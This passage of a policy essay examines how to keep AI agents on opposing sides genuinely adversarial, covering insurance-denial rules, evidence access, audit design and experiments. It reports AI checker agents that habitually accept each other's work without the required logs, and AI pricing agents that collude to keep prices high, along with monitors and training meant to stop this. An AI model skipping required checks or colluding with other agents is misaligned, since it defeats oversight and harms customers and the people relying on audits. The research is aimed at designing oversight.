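| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may deny care as medically unnecessary | The clinician may approve the software's recommendation without reading the record |
| Alabama | AI must base prior authorization decisions on the patient's own clinical history | Software can read the whole history and misunderstand it |
| Utah | Insurers must disclose that they use AI | The patient learns that AI took part, but not why the claim failed |
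| California | AI tools need periodic assessment and revision for accuracy | An insurer has little reason to look for wrongful denials |
| Texas | The insurance commissioner may inspect an automated system at any time | The commissioner has to choose to look |

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage are similar. Plans can't use software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances to decide whether care is medically necessary, and a health professional must review denials made on that ground. Medicaid rules require "an individual" with suitable expertise to decide but don't mention AI.

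These protections have large gaps. Most workers with employer insurance are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims, and federal law exempts those plans from most state insurance laws. The state laws also mostly cover decisions about medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer accepts the treatment but automatically lowers the payment. Some of the laws could disappear, because the Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome. KFF notes that the proposal would preserve general consumer protection laws, but it is unclear how many of the health insurance rules would survive.

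A requirement for human review can also have little effect in practice. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At five minutes per request, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours instead of about 100. Cigna disputed the report's description of its process. If the report is right, doctors were signing denials with little review even before insurers had today's AI agents.

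The outside reviewers who hear patients' appeals must be independent of the plan. For self-funded plans, federal guidance calls for rotating cases among at least three review organisations, which makes it harder for a plan to favour a lenient one. These safeguards don't make reviewers independent of the insurer's software. A reviewer who used the same model could repeat a mistake in the original denial, and no federal rule seems to require reviewers to check for this.

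### Proving what the other side's AI did

A patient who suspects that software wrongly denied her care needs evidence from the insurer. Discovery should provide it, but *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22". The party seeking access to the system must show why it needs it, which it often can't do without already having access. Even if it can, the other side may refuse on grounds such as trade secrets, privacy or cost.

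Disputes over TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA from crime scenes, show how difficult this can be. In 2015, a California appeals court refused to let a defendant see the source code, partly because published descriptions explained the method. A New Jersey court ruled the other way in 2021. The defence could point to a different program based on the same method, whose code had revealed an undocumented choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Experts found that choice only because another court had ordered the owner to release the code. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's code, and the court declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. Some of those refusals may have been justified, but the New Jersey case shows that a description of the method can omit a flaw in the code.

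Companies also argue that their software didn't make the decision. UnitedHealth has used this defence in a lawsuit by families who say an algorithm cut short their relatives' nursing care. Laws that require a clinician to decide may unintentionally strengthen the defence, because the insurer can name the doctor who signed and argue that the software is irrelevant. A court would then need to know what the doctor read, how long the review took and how often doctors overruled the software.

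Cen and colleagues identify seven things that one side may have and the other lack: the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They argue that one can sometimes substitute for another. For example, an insurer might refuse to hand over its model but let the patient's expert test it on altered versions of her record. If removing the word "acute" reversed the decision, the expert would learn that the word mattered without seeing the code. They propose that judges weigh such alternatives in a three-part test, starting from what the plaintiff would have to prove to win. An AI agent could reduce what the patient spends on expertise, but it can't analyse logs that the insurer won't release.

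Logs can also disappear before anyone asks for them, and a developer may replace the model that made the decision. Courts can order a company to keep evidence. One court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation*. Such an order reduces many people's privacy, and it can't recover what the company deleted earlier.

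Several recent rulings, however, protect prompts and drafts that a party makes with AI for a lawsuit. An insurer may therefore have to reveal how its software denied a claim but not how another agent prepared the insurer's defence. This distinction becomes difficult to apply if one agent does both jobs and keeps a single set of notes.

### Intent, agreement and a human signature

Existing law could close some of these gaps. Most American states have adopted a model law under which two software agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. This is contract law rather than competition law, but it suggests that courts can find an agreement without first deciding whether software has a mind. If two bidding agents exchanged messages and settled on a price, their owners would have a weak defence.

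Forbidding the conduct may not protect a company either. In 1972, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels after one of its purchasing agents, against instructions, threatened a supplier as part of an illegal boycott. The court could attribute the employee's actions and intent to the company. When an AI agent keeps prices high without communicating, there is no agreement and no employee whose intent a court could examine. The New York rent law offers one way around this, because liability depends on whether a landlord knowingly or recklessly used a certain kind of software.

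Rules that require a human signature ensure there is someone to blame, but that person may not have checked anything. Regulators could instead require evidence of the review, such as which pages a clinician opened and for how long. That evidence would have to come from the computer system, because an AI agent can write the clinician's notes.

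## Which designs have been shown to keep the opposition real?

A log of the pages a reviewer opened can prove that a review took place, but it gives the reviewer no incentive to look for faults. Researchers have tested ways to create that incentive for people at work and for AI agents in small games, but apparently not yet for AI agents in real courts, audits or tenders. The strongest result comes from pollution audits in India, where neither side used AI.

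### Auditors whom the company can't choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must have an auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

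Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator at 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system, which chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

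Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better firms.

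The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. This estimate is less secure than the one for honest reporting, because it depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The regulator's willingness to act probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the plants.

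The experiment can't show which of the new rules produced the results, because every plant in the new system was subject to all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The rules also reinforce one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat visits. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no say in the draw. The same software could assign AI agents.

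### Ending a habit of not checking

Gujarat's auditors were lenient because it made them money, but AI agents can stay lenient even after leniency is no longer rewarded. Cahyono found this with pairs of agents that checked each other's computer code. He let each pair play for rewards until both agents had accepted each other's work without the required log in two episodes. He then saved the pair's history and restarted from it repeatedly, changing one thing each time. He made 1,325 runs from 45 saved histories, 15 for each of three models. This let him compare each pair with itself, which researchers can't do with people.

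The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log after each change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One memory erased, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
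| One memory erased, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories erased, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was 10 points for each acceptance without the log. If the partner's work is right 87 percent of the time, an agent's own verdict then earns an average of −1.3 points for accepting and 1.3 for rejecting, but the agents had only four episodes to notice this 2.6-point difference. A message naming the violation worked much better on GPT-6-Luna and only modestly on the others. Still, a penalty on every acceptance without evidence has an advantage over a penalty on wrong acceptances, because in this game it never needs to exceed 10 points, however accurate the partner becomes. A penalty on wrong acceptances must keep growing as errors become rarer.

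Erasing one agent's memory in effect pairs a new agent with an old one. When rewards were stopped, the new agent always rejected, but the old agent still accepted in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts. When rewards continued, the new agent learned to accept too. Gemini pairs relapsed within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents started fresh. This suggests that rules requiring one auditor to rotate may work poorly if the fee and the client's habits stay the same.

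Erasing part of the agents' memory did not reliably end the habit. Cahyono deleted either their past messages, their private notes or the reasons given with each verdict, and the habit survived in eight of the nine combinations of model and deletion. The exception was GPT-6-Luna, which lost the habit when its past messages were removed. The same deletion had no effect on DeepSeek.

The habit also ended when the agents could follow the rule. Cahyono planted faults in one agent's work and told the agents that complete logs could now be sent. Agents that had been accepting work without the log then approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Luo and colleagues had less success in a version of the game where the log could be sent from the start. Their figures imply that untrained agents accepted 18 of 26 pieces of faulty work. Those faults were the agents' own mistakes, which may be harder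 to spot than planted ones. The models and some of the tasks also differed.

Cahyono tested three fast, inexpensive models, and stronger ones might behave differently. He used one kind of task and studied only pairs that had formed the habit within ten rewarded episodes, so he may overstate how persistent it is. More importantly, as Cahyono acknowledges, accepting a good summary was arguably sensible, because the agents could otherwise follow the rule only by rejecting everything. The study is therefore better evidence of how such a habit persists than of how often auditors would form one.

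### Rewarding the evidence instead of the outcome

Erasing memory also destroys useful knowledge, so Luo and colleagues tried to remove the habit through training instead. In their method, PROVE, a reviewer's score during training depends first on whether the reviewer received the complete log.

| What reached the reviewer | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, work correct | +1 | −1 |
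| Complete log, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

The reviewer scores highest by judging correctly when there is a log, but without one, rejecting always scores higher, even if 99.9 percent of the work is correct. Software compares texts to check whether the log arrived, so no model has to judge the evidence.

Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 192 interactions of six episodes each. They scored each message, note and verdict by the result it influenced, and separately rewarded the agents for solving their own tasks. Without that separate reward, the agents became worse at the tasks. They then tested the trained model on new tasks over ten episodes. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65 percent before training to 1 percent after, while task success went from 87 percent to 86.5 percent. The result held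 when they reworded the rule or changed the message limit. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts.

During these tests, the agents still received the old feedback, which favoured acceptance. The trained agents often noted criticism of their rejections but rarely changed their next verdict because of it. Real auditors face similar feedback, so this is the most encouraging result with AI checkers so far.

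The training did much less to help the reviewers find faults. When the log could be sent, the trained reviewers accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces of work, compared with 18 of 26 for the untrained reviewers. Nearly all the improvement in stopping bad work came from rejecting it when the log was missing. An auditor trained this way might insist on seeing a contract and then misread it. The method also needs a reliable way to confirm that the evidence arrived. This is easy for a bank statement but harder for an estimate of future losses, where people may disagree about what evidence is enough.

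### Methods borrowed from cartel enforcement

Competition authorities have long dealt with rivals who stop competing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the authorities' methods into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design, and governance (such as declarations and staff rotation). It suggests an AI version of each but includes no experiments. Other researchers have since tested several of these methods in simulated markets.

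Monitoring combined with sanctions reduced market division between AI agents in one experiment. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had two AI firms choose how much of two products to make. Left alone, the firms often divided the market, with each specialising in one product. The researchers then added software that watched public market data and gave suspected firms a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Firms that improved could regain their standing. Severe market division fell from 50 to 5.6 percent of runs, while a written ban without enforcement brought no reliable improvement. However, the monitor and the researchers' measure of success both looked for market division, so the agents could have avoided competing in another way that neither would detect.

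*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies for collusion, using the market and the profit-focused prompt of Fish and colleagues. Without a remedy, two AI sellers charged an average of $1.73, when the competitive price was $1.47. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the average to $1.58. A penalty that grew with the sellers' past overcharging lowered it to $1.51, although nobody told the agents how the penalty worked. Adding a third seller that set random prices around $1.47 lowered it to $1.33, slightly below the competitive price for a market with three sellers. Garra ran each condition only seven times, with one model. The third seller also took customers from the other two, so part of its effect was ordinary competition.

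These penalties seem to have worked better than Cahyono's partly because they applied from the start, before the agents had formed a habit, and over many more rounds.

Telling agents not to collude has given contradictory results. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a simple instruction not to do so lowered two patient sellers' prices to 29 percent below the competitive level. But the DeepSeek-R1 agents in the study that proposed certification kept prices high despite a similar instruction. A public buyer can't rely on an instruction whose effect depends so heavily on the model and the wording.

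Leniency, which reduces or waives the penalty for a colluder who reports the others, has the least evidence from AI. Among people, it works by giving partners a reason to report one another. The truck maker MAN avoided a European fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes that AI agents pay a deposit as security for honest conduct and earn a reward for reporting collusion. It proves that reporting is the better choice if the deposit is large enough and agents care only about their payoffs. But two agents that never agreed to anything may have nothing to confess, and an agent could make false reports to hurt a rival. The paper tries to discourage false reports by requiring a second deposit from the reporter.

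The table ranks the designs roughly by the strength of the evidence. Apart from Gujarat, the examples involving people come from Idowu and colleagues.

| Design | Evidence from people | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, independent pay and repeat checks | Field experiment with 473 plants | None |
| Complete evidence, or erasing both memories | None for erasing memory | Ended the habit in one game with three models |
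| Reward for having seen the evidence | None | Large effect in one game with one model |
| Monitoring with rising sanctions | Long used against cartels | Large effect in simulated markets |
| A new competitor | A fourth mobile operator unsettled three rivals in France | Lower prices in small simulations |
| Replacing one checker | Common practice | Relapse while rewards continued |
| Instructions or declarations | Common practice | Contradictory |
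| Leniency | Has exposed large cartels | Mostly theory |

### Fees, caps and loser-pays rules

All of these designs address agents that contest each other too little. None would stop two diligent agents from overwhelming a judge with accurate filings. There is much less evidence from AI on measures against escalation, but the earlier contest model can help compare them. In that model, two automated sides dispute $100,000, each page costs $12.50, and the side that files more pages is more likely to win. The table shows what each measure would do if the two cases were equally strong.

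| Rule | Pages the judge receives | Spending by each side |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4,000 | $25,000 |
| Fee of $37.50 per page | 1,000 | $25,000, including $18,750 in fees |
| Limit of 500 pages per side | 1,000 | $6,250 |
| Loser repays half of the winner's costs | 8,000 | $50,000 |

The fee doesn't save the parties any money, but it sends three quarters of their spending to the court, which could use the money to hire staff. It also reduces the advantage of being the only automated side. If the opponent still pays $50 per page to write by hand, the fee lowers the automated side's chance of winning from 80 to 64 percent. But a poor litigant may be unable to pay the fee, and if the court waives it for one side only, that side can write more cheaply than its opponent.

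Loser-pays rules have a surprising effect. Suppose the loser repays a share s of the winner's costs, each page costs c, and the two sides file x and y pages. A side's average cost, after allowing for its chance of winning, is then

(1 − s)·c·x + s·c·y

Under a loser-pays rule, each page a party files costs it only (1 − s)·c, because it may recover part of the money. If the loser repays everything, another page costs nothing on average, and the model puts no limit on filing. The rule can still discourage weak claims. If a claim is worth $50,000 and a trial costs each side a fixed $10,000, suing is worthwhile above a 20 percent chance of winning when each side pays its own costs, and above about 29 percent when the loser pays for both. Loser-pays rules are therefore better suited to reducing the number of cases than their length.

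Of the measures in the table, a page limit looks best. It is also the only one that has had anything like a test with AI, when the debate experiment limited the Gemini critic's word count. But a page limit gives parties a reason to split one dispute into several. Courts would probably need to combine it with a fee for each new case, and let a judge grant more pages to a party that shows what it needs them for.

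### When sharing a system removes the dispute

Opponents could also agree on a rule in advance. For example, a hospital and an insurer might decide which laboratory results count as anemia and let one system apply that rule to every bill.

Suppose the two dispute 10,000 such diagnoses a year, each worth $3,000, and spend $60 between them on each. A shared system would save $600,000. But if it approved 200 false diagnoses that the insurer would have caught, the insurer would overpay by the same amount. Both organisations might still prefer the system, because premiums would cover the overpayment. Without the disputes, nobody would know whether the number of false diagnoses was 200 or 2,000.

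Opponents who share data, such as laboratory results, can each find what the other left out, as Milgrom and Roberts's theory requires. But if they share the software that makes the judgement, they lose the second opinion and take on the same errors. An intermediate design would use the shared system for most bills but send a random 5 percent to the two sides' separate tools. At $60 each, those 500 disputes would cost $30,000 and expose on average about ten of the 200 mistakes, enough to show that the rule needs fixing. This design resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but no study seems to have tried it with AI on both sides.

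### A specification for one audit

These results can be combined in the yearly audit of a medium-sized listed manufacturer whose own AI agents prepare its accounts.

The audit regulator picks the audit firm by random draw among qualified firms and pays it a flat fee from a levy on all listed companies. The firm supplies the auditing agent. Before the draw, the company discloses which models it used, and the regulator excludes any firm whose agent misses the same errors in a set of past cases as those models do. Good evidence supports the random draw and the independent fee, but it concerns people rather than AI agents. The exclusion rule is untested. The arrangement would be hard to extend to the largest banks because few firms can audit them.

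The auditing agent reads the ledgers and contracts directly, and gets account balances from the company's banks instead of the company's summaries. It uses both risk and a fresh random draw to choose which entries to examine, and the company doesn't learn the selection in advance. If a document is missing, the agent can request it, look for other evidence or leave the entry open for a person. The company's agent may answer each objection once, within a word limit, and may answer again only if it has new documents.

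Each year the agent starts with an empty memory. The firm gives it the company's documents and a list of unresolved questions, but no earlier verdicts, reasons or conversations with the company. Starting empty is safer than deleting selected parts of the old memory, because partial deletion often failed in Cahyono's experiment. The agent must relearn some facts about the business, which takes time. The regulator keeps the full record so that someone can still investigate a past failure.

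The developer trains the agent with PROVE's scores, so approving an entry without the required evidence always counts against it. A second team, using a different model, re-examines a random fifth of the entries that the agent approved. If the agent approved 400 entries and four were wrong, this sample has only a 59 percent chance of including any of the four. The regulator therefore also adds 20 false entries, based on real past misstatements, to the agent's copy of the ledger. An agent that has stopped checking will miss all 20, even in a year when the company made no mistakes. The firm earns a bonus for finding the false entries and for agreeing with the second team, and loses it for raising many unfounded objections.

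A partner at the firm still signs the opinion, after personally examining the open questions and some of the approved entries. The regulator could introduce the scheme as Gujarat did, for a randomly chosen half of the eligible companies. The second team would re-examine entries in both halves, and the regulator would compare how many errors the first audits had missed in each half.
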